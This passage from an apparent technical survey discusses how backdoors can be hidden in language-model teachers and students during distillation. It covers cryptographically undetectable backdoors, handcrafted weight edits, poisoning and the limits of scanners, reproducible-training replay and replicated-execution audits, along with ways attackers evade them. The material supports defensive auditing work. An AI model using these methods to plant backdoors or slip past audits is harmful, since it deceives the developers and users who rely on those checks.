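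A teacher's weights are produced by training, so they have no human-readable source code to be checked against. There is also no specification for individual weights, so nobody can say that a value of 0.34 is an error and should be 0.31. Ordinary security tools still work on the code that comes with a model, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends scanning that code for malware. However, a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious code for these tools to find.

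In principle, an auditor could state a property, such as "the model never recommends this shop", and have a program prove that it holds for every input. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that such programs stall on models with billions of parameters. The auditor would also have to know which property to state.

Interpretability research is the closest equivalent to disassembling a compiler's binary. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed trigger switched the output from English to French or German. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into simpler components called features. Some features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but these did not necessarily control the language switch. Suppressing certain other features did stop the switch. The researchers found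 all of these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, but an auditor of a suspect teacher does not know the trigger.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that better tools cannot always solve the problem. They consider a client who pays a company to train a classifier. A malicious company runs its own version of the training, which yields a classifier and a secret key. With the key, the company can change any input very slightly and so change the classifier's answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell such classifiers from honestly trained ones. (An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the classifier's size.)

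Their black-box theorem applies to any classifier that the client can only query. The attacker adds a checker for digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. The altered classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves as before. To find an input on which the two versions differ, the client would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. A client who reads the weights might notice the checker, but still could not find an input that activates it.

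The white-box theorem is stronger, because the client has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of network with one hidden layer. In the first kind, each hidden unit computes cos(2π(*g*·*x* + *b*)), where *x* is the input and *g* and *b* are random numbers that training never changes. Training sets only the output weights, and the sign of the weighted sum decides the class. The attacker draws the random numbers so that adding a secret vector to the input shifts the value in the inner brackets by about one half, plus some whole number, in every unit. This reverses the sign of every cosine. With invented numbers, take two units with output weights 2 and 1 and bracket values 0.1 and 0.3:

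Original input: 2 × 0.809 + 1 × (−0.309) = 1.309

With the secret vector: 2 × (−0.809) + 1 × 0.309 = −1.309

The predicted class flips. To notice the tampering, the client would have to find a hidden pattern shared by the apparently random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this is as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which underlie much of the cryptography meant to resist quantum computers. For the second kind of network, they instead assume that it is hard to find a small group of fully connected nodes hidden in a large random graph.

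In the white-box attack, the company runs the agreed program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that the company followed the procedure would rule out the backdoor only if it also covered the source of those numbers. Repeating the training with the same numbers would reproduce the backdoor, just as rebuilding with Thompson's compiler reproduces his backdoor. The client could prevent this attack by supplying the random numbers.

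Two later papers extend the white-box result. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends it to deep networks and to auditors with unlimited computing power. The result requires that the first layer be a fixed random compression of the input, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers. The backdoor lets the attacker find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output, which is different from planting an answer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to pretrained image classifiers.

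### What the theorems leave open for language models

None of these white-box results covers a language model of the usual design. Bogdanov and colleagues describe another construction for language models, but it depends on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program that is still far from practical. Even its clean models must contain scrambled circuits. The theorems therefore rule out a scanner guaranteed to work on every model, but they do not show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a teacher that developers would download today.

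*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, which for a language model are the planted responses. If an attacker installs a trigger rule with 10,000 labeled examples, a defender with 10,000 examples of the same kind can run the same training and get a model that recognizes the trigger equally well. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

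Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. The backdoored models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. A harder rule multiplied each number by a secret coefficient, added the results and checked the remainder after division by 1,024. Both groups of models were then about 50 percent accurate, which is chance.

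This argument assumes the defender already has inputs labeled as triggers or non-triggers, but a developer who merely suspects that a teacher is poisoned lacks these labels. Kaneko also tried labels from an existing trigger-search method, on triggers that required several strings at once. This worked with up to eight strings, though it usually took more examples with three or more, and most runs failed with ten. The search also used the planted reply, which a developer would not know. The theorem does not apply to an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights.

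### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Two of the researchers behind the 2022 theorems later looked for a defense that does not depend on detection. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, start from an old technique for correcting programs that are right on most inputs. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, and an attacker has made it give a wrong answer for 17 + 25. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for three other results:

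17 + 60 = 77

25 − 60 = 65 (because −35 and 65 differ by 100)

77 + 65 = 42 (the last two digits of 142)

The final answer is correct, and the user never asked about 17 + 25. The attacker cannot predict which sums the user will request. The user can make an error very unlikely by repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common answer.

If the correct answers lie close to a linear function, the user can query the model at random pairs of points on lines through the input of interest, extrapolate from each pair to that input, and take the median. The number of queries does not grow with the number of input variables. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for polynomials and for a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. These methods work however the attacker built the model, as long as it is accurate on average, which the user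 can test.

These guarantees need a known rule linking the right answer for one input to the right answers for others, and nobody has such a rule for open-ended prompts. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) analyzes a related game between attacker and defender and concludes that efficient defense is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

Distillation on clean prompts can remove a backdoor that nobody has found. It removed one with the rare trigger "SUDO", but backdoors with composite triggers survived, so removal is not guaranteed.

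### Weights edited after training

An attacker can add a backdoor without interfering with training. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022), in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, edited the weights of trained image classifiers. They switched off neurons one at a time to find those that barely affected accuracy. They then strengthened the weights leading into some of these neurons, until the neurons responded to the trigger and little else, and connected them to the attacker's chosen class.

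The trigger worked at least 96 percent of the time, and accuracy fell by about three percentage points at most. The edits took between a few minutes and an hour and needed as few as 50 sample pictures. Hong and colleagues also adjusted the neurons so that ordinary pictures barely activated them, which keeps later training from changing the edited weights much. After five more rounds of training on clean pictures, the trigger still worked at least 88 percent of the time.

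If someone edits the weights after training, even a complete and truthful training record no longer describes the released file. The record can be matched to that file only if someone computed a digest of the weights when training ended and the released file has the same digest. Hong and colleagues compare the auditor to a customer who receives a compiled program, for which no automated tool can find every possible backdoor. They suggest asking the trainer to prove that the file came from the agreed training, but note that hardware variation makes this difficult.

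### Current scanners

Scanners can still be useful against attackers who use simpler methods. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that exploits models' tendency to memorize poisoned examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and has it generate a continuation under 510 different settings for choosing tokens. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger. The scanner collects recurring strings and tries each one in front of ordinary prompts. It looks for strings that the model processes almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and that make its output more predictable and unlike its normal answer. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behavior. An incomplete trigger is often enough, since many backdoors also respond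 to fragments.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, never runs the suspect model. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly even in clean models, so Khilar compares each score with those from about five clean fine-tunes of the same base model:

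*z* = (token's score − average score in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

In an invented example, a common word scores 9.0 against a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so *z* = 0.5. A trigger word scores only 3.0, but its clean average is 1.0 and its standard deviation is 0.2, so *z* = 10. In one real test, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

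A developer who can only query the teacher has weaker options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) repeatedly feeds a model's output back to it as the next prompt and checks for planted behavior.

| Test | What the auditor needs | Backdoors tested | Found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's files, and runs of the model | Fixed trigger with a fixed reply or insecure code | 36 of 41 models (fixed reply), 5 of 6 (insecure code) | 0 of 13 clean models |
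| Khilar | The weights, the base model and about five clean fine-tunes | Short phrase that makes the model agree with wrong answers | 14 of 14 models | 0 of 6 clean models |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* | Queries only | Triggers in six fine-tuned models | 2.16% of attempts | 0.17% of attempts |

The false-alarm figures come from few clean models. A scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20 percent would still have about a 5 percent chance of clearing all 13. Khilar's method at first flagged two of the six clean models, which had trained at a different learning rate, and stopped flagging them only after a correction for the size of the weight changes. The rates in the last row are per attempt, so the overall rates rise with repeated attempts. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would reveal a trigger in a backdoored model 89 percent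 of the time and raise a false alarm in a clean one 16 percent of the time.

Model size is another limit. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models with up to 14 billion parameters, but Khilar tested none above 0.5 billion. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose score (0.5 is chance) fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on those with 7 billion.

The tests also favor fixed triggers. In the 125 language models in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research program, the triggers were random sentences or pairs of them. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a backdoor that responds to a topic, an obsession with Harry Potter. When the model wrote 512 texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor. The study did not run Microsoft's complete scanner,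 but the result casts doubt on the scanner's first step for triggers of this kind.

The backdoors most relevant to distillation may be even harder to detect. A student that learned a composite trigger from logits may never have seen a complete poisoned example, so it may have none to reproduce. A dormant backdoor causes no misbehavior in the teacher for a scanner to find. Khilar's method examines only the difference from the base model, so it would miss a backdoor already in the base model. Attackers who know how a detector works can lower its success rate further, sometimes without weakening the backdoor.

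### What inspection adds to a record of the teacher's making

A scanner's positive result is more useful than a negative one, because the developer can test the reported trigger on the teacher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 teachers have backdoors, five of a type the scanner detects 88 percent of the time and five of a type it always misses. The scanner would catch four or five and pass the other five or six as clean. With a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, it would also flag about ten clean teachers, so someone has to check every alarm.

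Finding the trigger does not show where the backdoor is. When Khilar restored the original values of all the weights the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97 percent of the time. A developer who gets a confirmed alarm should therefore discard the teacher rather than try to repair it.

Scanning is still worth doing when the teacher comes with good records, because it examines the file the developer will use, including any edits made after training. Records can also reveal things that a scan misses. For instance, the dormant attack on image classifiers requires the attacker to train a stand-in student alongside the teacher, and a reviewer with the real training code could ask what that student was for. The developer should scan the base model as well as the finished teacher, since a backdoor in the base model may predate the teacher's records.

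## Measured attempts at reproducible training, and what replaying a distillation shows

Because a scan can miss a backdoor, a developer may also want to verify where a model's weights came from. The most direct way is to repeat the training from its declared inputs and compare the new weights' digest with the published file's, as with reproducible builds. A developer could check a downloaded teacher this way, and customers could check the developer's student. But two untampered runs of the same recipe rarely give identical weights.

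### Why the same recipe gives different weights

Neural networks mostly use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The computer rounds the result of each addition to fit, so the order of the additions matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 → 1,000 + 4 → 1,000

1,000 + (4 + 4) → 1,000 + 8 → 1,010

In the first order, both 4s are lost to rounding, while in the second, 1,008 is rounded up to 1,010. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Adding 10⁻⁶ to 10⁸ and then subtracting 10⁸ gives 0, but subtracting first gives the correct 10⁻⁶.

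Training involves very long sums. Graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of this work, split each sum among many processing units. In a common implementation of attention, the operation that relates tokens to one another, each unit adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition varies. When Qiang and colleagues repeated the same gradient computation ten times, the largest deviation averaged 0.00024 for one type of attention and 0.00049 for another.

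Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe several other causes:

- Some chips compute *a* × *b* + *c* as one fused operation and round once. Others round after the multiplication and again after the addition. With three digits, 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36 gives 0.0053 in the fused version and 0.01 in the other.
- Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default.
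- The same seed, the starting value of a random-number generator, produces different random numbers on different kinds of chips.
- The order of the training examples often depends on how many GPUs share the work.

The parallel layout, which is how a program divides the model and the data among GPUs, also affects how sums are grouped. One GPU might add four numbers as ((*a* + *b*) + *c*) + *d*, and two GPUs as (*a* + *b*) + (*c* + *d*). In *Different Parallelism, Same Bits*, Zhu, Xin and colleagues (2026) measured how far a tiny difference spreads by changing one number for one token by a single rounding unit, in a system that otherwise gave identical results. On later tokens, the model's log-probabilities changed by 69 to 91 percent of the usual difference between two separate programs running the same model.

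### Deterministic and bitwise reproducible training

Training is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a mode for this, but *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that its guarantee covers only one release on one platform. Bitwise reproducible training also gives exactly the same bits on different hardware, whereas deterministic training can give different results on another GPU model.

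Deterministic training is possible at very different scales. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, trained a medical model with 1.8 million parameters several times on the same hardware, and each run produced a file with the same digest. The method uses no random seed because formulas determine both the starting weights and the order of the batches. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a much larger model, as deterministic from end to end.

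By definition, a reproducible build can specify its environment, so a deterministic training run on a specified GPU model arguably qualifies. But few outsiders can obtain dozens of the specified data-center GPUs, whereas anyone can install a specified compiler version for free. Bitwise reproducibility matters because it lets people check a run on the machines they already have.

### From approximate checks to exact replay

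Earlier methods were designed to tolerate the variation. In proof-of-learning, proposed in 2021, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the weights. A verifier then repeats some of the training steps between them and accepts results that are close enough. A later method, proof-of-training-data, tests whether a training record is consistent with the declared data. Donaghy and colleagues object that such methods give only probabilistic assurance and can miss a backdoor, because a few examples may be enough to plant one.

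In the earlier toy case, the two students' corpora differed by one answer, so a weight ended at 0.480 in one student and 0.482 in the other. A verifier who tolerated differences of up to 0.005 would have accepted either student as trained on the other's corpus.

If honest runs match bit for bit, the verifier needs no tolerance, and two parties can settle a dispute with little computation. Verde, a 2025 system from some of the Open-1B researchers, does this through refereed delegation. Two parties carry out the same training and record a digest after every step. If their final digests differ, a referee uses binary search to find the first step on which they disagree, which takes at most 17 comparisons for a run of 80,957 steps. The referee then recomputes only that step, or even a single operation within it. This works as long as at least one party is honest.

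### How Open-1B replays a cluster's work on one device

Open-1B is a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that the company Gensyn published in September 2026. Donaghy and colleagues trained it on 400 billion tokens with a method that lets outsiders repeat any step. Its library of operations, RepOps, adds numbers in a fixed order on every supported chip and never fuses multiplication with addition. It also replaces extremely small numbers with zero on every chip, because Apple's GPUs do so by default. Each random number depends only on the seed and its position in the sequence, so the hardware cannot affect it.

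The training data form a single sequence of windows, each 4,097 tokens long. The seed and the list of data files determine this sequence completely. If 48 GPUs share a step, each takes every 48th window. Changing the number of GPUs changes which GPU processes a window but not which step uses it. (PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a data loader with a similar property, so this part no longer requires special software from Gensyn.)

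During most of the run, a step covered 1,152 sequences, and each of the 48 GPUs processed six small batches of four. An auditor's program does the same work on one device:

1. It computes the gradients for the first GPU's six batches, one after another, and adds them up.
2. It repeats this for the other GPUs and adds the results for the eight GPUs of each machine in ascending order.
3. It combines the totals of the six machines in the same pairs as the cluster did.
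4. It updates the weights and compares their digest with the published one.

Gensyn published a digest for every step and the complete weights for every hundredth step. Someone who wants to check step 1,050 would presumably start from the weights at step 1,000 and replay the next 50 steps.

The device can be a consumer GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer, but it needs patience. On one machine with eight H100 GPUs, Open-1B's software processed 42,100 tokens per second, or about 5,300 per GPU. At that speed, a single H100 would need about 15 minutes for one step from the main part of the run and about two years and five months for the whole run. A consumer device would take longer. Donaghy and colleagues therefore want many auditors to check different steps. (How likely such spot checks are to catch one altered step depends on how many steps they cover.)

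Engineering problems forced the researchers to restart the run several times, which gave the method a partial test. After each restart, the original cluster repeated some steps, and the researchers compared the new digests with the earlier ones. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *CertiSum* that the Open-1B paper does not report a replay on a different number of devices, although that is what an outside auditor would do.

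### What reproducibility costs

Training Open-1B took 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each. To measure how much reproducibility slowed training, Donaghy and colleagues implemented the same model and recipe in ordinary PyTorch. The PyTorch version was 6.8 times faster than their software on one machine and 5.2 times faster on six. The gap narrowed partly because the cluster's slow network reduced PyTorch's speed by a larger fraction.

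These ratios understate the slowdown because they leave out the time spent computing digests, about six seconds per step. With digests included, Open-1B ran at 169,400 tokens per second on six machines and PyTorch ran at 1,136,000, a ratio of 6.7. The ratios also understate the slowdown because Open-1B did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit integers, while the PyTorch version used 16-bit numbers. When both used 16-bit numbers, PyTorch was 12.2 times faster on one machine.

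The slowdown also lowered the model's quality because it limited training to a tenth of the data used for OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size. Open-1B scored 50.1 on a set of ten benchmarks, while OLMo 2 1B scored 61.5.

The same slowdown hardly matters for a small distillation. If a developer trains a student of Open-1B's size on 3,000 responses of 400 tokens each, one pass through these 1.2 million tokens takes under four minutes on one GPU at 5,300 tokens per second. The developer could easily make this training reproducible and pay for outsiders to repeat it. Most of the cost of a complete check would come from repeating the training of the teacher and the base models, which used far more data.

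### Cheaper methods

Much of Open-1B's overhead comes from supporting many kinds of hardware, so deterministic training on one kind of GPU has less overhead. To make attention deterministic, a program can force the processing units to add their results in a fixed order, but units that finish early then have to wait. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduces the speed of attention's backward pass, which computes the gradients, by up to 37.9 percent. Their method starts the units on different parts of the work, so fewer of them have to add to the same total at once. This made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times faster and sped up whole model layers by about 5 percent on average.

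Attention is only part of training, so the overhead for a complete run can be much smaller. Rhyner and colleagues list a 2 percent overhead for NVIDIA's October 2026 work on Megatron, its training software. That work guarantees identical results only when a run is repeated with the same parallel layout on the same hardware.

Their own method, CertiSum, avoids rounding instead of fixing the order of the additions. On the three-digit machine, 100 + 4 + 4 gives 108 in any order because no intermediate result needs a fourth digit. CertiSum trains with 4-bit numbers, which have so few significant digits that GPUs can often add their products exactly. In one test, 99.2 percent of matrix multiplication results fit in the 24 binary digits available. The program checks many of these cases with little computation and uses slower, exact arithmetic for the rest. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters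 identically on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs for 200 steps.

| Method | Result stays the same across | Reported cost | Part of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deterministic attention, measured by Qiang and colleagues | Repeated runs | Up to 37.9% lower speed | Backward pass of attention |
| NVIDIA's Megatron, as listed by Rhyner and colleagues | Repeated runs | 2% more time | Training |
| Zhu and colleagues | Parallel layouts | 2% less to 4% more time per step | Forward pass (computing outputs) |
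| CertiSum, by Rhyner and colleagues | Parallel layouts, NVIDIA and AMD GPUs | 11.8–60.5% more time with larger inputs | Training with 4-bit numbers |
| Open-1B, by Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs, ordinary processors | 5.2–6.8 times the time | Training |

The rows use different models and baselines, so the figures show only rough magnitudes. CertiSum's overhead is relative to 4-bit training without the method, and 200 steps are few compared with Open-1B's 80,957. Still, the result suggests that bitwise reproducible training need not take several times the resources of ordinary training.

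### Regenerating a teacher's responses

Replaying the student's training requires only the stored transfer corpus. Checking that the corpus came from the declared teacher also requires running the teacher again and getting the same responses. Tiny rounding differences can change these responses. Suppose the program picks "yes" if a random number is below the probability of "yes", and the random number is 0.6. With a probability of 0.600001 it picks "yes", but with 0.599999 it picks another word, and the rest of the response may then be entirely different.

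Always choosing the most likely token removes random sampling, but outputs can still vary because two tokens can be almost equally likely. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model, prompt and software still give different outputs on different GPUs.

Even on one GPU, other people's requests can affect a response, because a server processes requests in batches and the batch size changes how the program groups its sums. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab removed this dependence and got identical outputs in 1,000 repeated runs. The method's overhead was about 61.5 percent. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (LMSYS, 2025) describes a method that reduces the overhead to 34.35 percent and also supports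 random sampling. A developer who generates the corpus once may find this overhead acceptable.

An outsider with different hardware needs a method that gives the same results on both machines. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, runs models entirely with integers, whose sums do not depend on the order of addition. A small Qwen model gave the same digest on two different types of processor, and a model with 107 billion parameters gave the same answer on three networked machines as on one. The method does not make inference faster. In one test, the integer version's most likely token differed from the ordinary version's at 3 of 512 positions. The integer version therefore could not reliably reproduce responses from the ordinary one, so the developer would have to use the integer version when first generating the corpus.

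On-policy distillation requires both kinds of replay at once. The student writes new responses throughout training, so one different token changes what the teacher scores, which changes the student's next update. LMSYS has shown that a related kind of training, in which a model learns from its own outputs, can be deterministic. Two runs with a Qwen model produced identical curves.

### What to record for a replayable distillation

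Hatta proposes that the maker of a reproducible AI system provide a machine-readable list of every input, including the exact data, the starting weights or their seed, and the software and hardware. A distillation needs a longer list because the teacher's responses are themselves computed.

| Input | What to record |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Digests of the weights and the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), and any system prompt |
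| Prompts | The exact text, and any rule or model that filtered the prompts or responses |
| Sampling | Temperature, length limit and the random seed for each response |
| Inference software | Versions, settings, type of GPU and kernels (the small programs that carry out single operations on it) |
| Transfer corpus | A digest of the text or logits that the teacher produced |
| Student's starting point | A digest of the base model, and the seed for any weights added before training |
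| Data order | The seed and the rule that assign each example to a step |
| Training software | Code, loss function, settings, kernels, type of GPU and parallel layout |

Some of the requirements for repeatable training are easy to overlook. vLLM's *Reproducibility* explains how to make a combined generation and training system repeatable. The user has to remove one attention library, turn on deterministic modes in two programs, and set three more variables, one of which fixes how GPUs combine their results.

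Logits also take up a lot of space. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and two bytes per logit, 3,000 responses of 200 tokens each would fill about 154 gigabytes. If the teacher's inference is deterministic, the developer can keep only the digest and regenerate the logits when someone wants to check them. Otherwise the developer has to store the logits themselves, because nobody could reproduce them exactly.

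### When the teacher is available only through an API

Many developers use a teacher through an API, which sends their requests to a company's servers. They never receive the teacher's weights, so they cannot compute its digest or run it elsewhere. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that these services are not deterministic in practice, even at temperature 0, when the model always chooses the most likely token.

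The developer can still save every response on arrival, record a digest of the corpus and make the student's training reproducible. Outsiders could then confirm that the student came from that corpus and that nobody edited the corpus after the digest was recorded. They could not confirm that the responses came from the named teacher, because a dishonest developer could have written some of them or the provider could have switched models partway through.

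Repeating some of the requests to the teacher later gives weak evidence of whether someone edited the stored answers. A different answer might mean tampering, but it might also come from rounding, a larger batch or an updated model. A stored refusal would be suspicious if the teacher now consistently answers that request normally, though it would not show who was responsible.

The provider could do better by using deterministic inference and letting an auditor with access to the weights regenerate a sample of responses. It could also sign each response together with the model's digest. Both options require the provider's cooperation, and neither would reveal a backdoor in the teacher.

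### Which backdoors a replay exposes

Donaghy and colleagues say that Open-1B makes it possible for the first time to detect backdoors planted with undisclosed data. If a trainer secretly adds poisoned examples at step 500, the published digest for that step will not match the result of a replay from the declared data. If the trainer publishes the honest digest instead, the next step will not follow from it. Either way, somebody has to replay the right step to find the mismatch. The researchers also say that the final digest of the run proves the model was trained exactly as declared, but that digest alone proves nothing, because a dishonest trainer can compute a digest of any file.

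The table applies the same reasoning to a distillation, assuming that everything is bitwise reproducible and that auditors replay all of it.

| Tampering | Replay of the student's training | Replay that also regenerates the teacher's responses |
|---|---|---|
| The trainer uses examples missing from the declared corpus | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Someone edits the student's weights after training | Mismatch | Mismatch |
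| Someone edits a response before the trainer declares the corpus | Match | Mismatch |
| The teacher has a backdoor | Match | Match |
| The trainer chooses harmful random numbers or a harmful data order | Match | Match |
| The trainer and all auditors use the same tampered software | Match | Match |

Replay thus detects the handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues if an attacker adds them to a student after training, but it does not detect a poisoned teacher. In that case, a match would confirm that the student learned from the poisoned responses. Donaghy and colleagues accept a similar limit for their own model, saying that an audit does not remove a model's biases but lets the auditor be certain which biases may be present.

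Harmful random numbers, such as those in the attack by Goldwasser and colleagues, are easier to prevent. The parties could choose the seed together after the trainer has declared everything else, or replace the random numbers with formulas, as Shkolnikov does.

The risk in the last row resembles the tampered "strip" tool in NixOS. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as proprietary, and every audit of Open-1B relies on it. If RepOps contained malicious code that changed the weights, each replay would change them in the same way, so the digests would match.

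Diverse double-compiling with a second, independently written training library could reveal this. In ordinary training, rounding would make the two results differ. But Rhyner and colleagues note that the correctly rounded value of a sum is unique, so two libraries that compute it exactly must agree, whatever order they use. The libraries would also have to compute every other operation identically, such as the exponential function, which libraries round differently. With fixed-order methods such as Open-1B's, the second library would also have to copy the order of every sum. No one has yet tried either approach as a test for tampering.

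### Replaying the teacher's own training

The natural response to a poisoned teacher is to replay the teacher's training too, and then the training of its base model and of any model that wrote its training data. Hatta proposes a related requirement, recursive verifiability, for AI systems that modify themselves. Such a system would keep a signed log of every intermediate version, every change to its training code and every dataset it generated, and each modified version would have to remain reproducible. Hatta compares this to copyleft, a software license whose terms automatically apply to modified versions of a program.

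In distillation, a student would count as verified only if its teacher did. This would help against a "pop-up" attack, because the data that poisoned an earlier generation would have to appear in that generation's records, where a reviewer could look for them. If the maker left them out, a replay of that generation would fail. But the chain ends in data that people wrote or collected, and somebody still has to recognize poison there without help from replay.

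Hatta calls recursive verifiability a research target and gives no cost estimate, but says that requiring most organizations to reproduce a trillion-parameter model is unrealistic at 2026 prices. Open-1B's figures allow a rough estimate of the computing time for a smaller teacher. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so a teacher with 32 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens would need about 500 times as much as Open-1B, or some 1,200 years on one H100 with Gensyn's software. More efficient methods might reduce this severalfold. Hatta suggests starting with small, specialized models and letting outsiders repeat only parts of the training.

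However much a developer spends, replaying an existing teacher's training can produce a match only if the original run was deterministic and its maker recorded all the inputs. Companies that release models such as Qwen publish the weights but not the complete training data, and Donaghy and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot exactly reproduce even models with fully public data, such as OLMo and Pythia. For now, a developer who requires a teacher whose training can be replayed has to accept a small and comparatively weak one such as Open-1B.

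## Comparing students and training runs from independent sources

If repeated training doesn't produce identical files, a developer can check whether the resulting models differ more than models from untampered runs usually do. This requires a measure of how differently two models behave and enough untampered runs to show how much they normally differ. Researchers have tested this approach in simulations of companies that train models for other people. Testing a teacher this way is harder because unpoisoned teachers differ from one another far more than untampered training runs do.

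### Repeating parts of a training run

In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) consider a client who sends a dataset and a training program to a cloud provider. A dishonest provider could secretly add poisoned examples and return a backdoored model. To detect this, the client has one provider, the primary server, carry out the whole run and downloads the weights after each stretch of, say, 2,000 steps. For a few randomly chosen stretches, the client sends the same starting weights and instructions to other providers and compares the results.

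Comparing weights directly is risky because an attacker can plant a backdoor with a very low learning rate, which barely changes the weights. Jia and colleagues mainly use a behavioral distance called Zest. It covers up parts of reference pictures, records how each model classifies the altered pictures, and estimates how much each part contributed to the model's decision. Two models are close if the same parts matter to both.

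The client assumes that a certain share of the servers are honest but does not know which ones. If 8 of 16 servers are honest, 28 of the 120 pairs consist of two honest servers. The method sorts the distances between all 120 pairs and finds the 28 consecutive values with the smallest variance, which should come from the honest pairs. An honest primary server should have at least seven distances that fit into this group. The method checks the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which estimates whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution.

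Jia and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers with eight honest servers and eight malicious ones that each planted a different backdoor. Across 15 combinations of datasets and training settings, it classified 239 of 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server. Attackers who knew the method trained their models to imitate a clean model on partly covered images, but still could not get close enough to the honest group to avoid detection.

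Accuracy fell to 74 percent when the repeated stretch was at the very start of training, where honest runs from random weights diverge more. Jia and colleagues consider this a minor problem because models tend to forget a backdoor planted so early. Raising the learning rate tenfold also made the honest group hard to find.

Jia and colleagues tested their method on text by having three honest and two malicious servers fine-tune BERT, a language model, to sort news articles by topic. The method correctly identified all five servers as honest or malicious. But Zest, the distance measure it uses to compare models, only works for classifiers. Jia and colleagues knew of no comparable measure for models that generate text, as most student models do.

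The statistical test also needs about six honest servers. With three honest servers out of five, it compares two distances with three others. Even if the two sets didn't overlap at all, that would happen by chance 20 percent of the time, too often to meet the test's 1 percent threshold. For small groups, Jia and colleagues switched to a different outlier test, but they call its threshold arbitrary.

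The method assumes that malicious servers don't cooperate. If several of them plant the same backdoor, their models resemble one another and form a tight group. If there are at least as many malicious servers as honest ones, the client may mistake their group for the honest one.

### How much of a run the repeats cover

Suppose the run has *T* steps and the client repeats *m* stretches of *k* steps on a total of *n* servers, including the primary one. If an attacker tampers with a single step, then:

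chance that a repeated stretch includes that step = *m* × *k* / *T*

extra training = *m* × *k* × (*n* − 1) steps

One of the experiments had about 90,000 steps, or 45 stretches of 2,000. Repeating five of these stretches on three servers covers 10,000 steps, or about 11 percent of the run. The two additional servers perform 20,000 steps in total, which adds about 22 percent to the training.

| Stretches repeated | Results compared per stretch | Chance of covering one tampered step | Extra training |
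|---|---|---|---|
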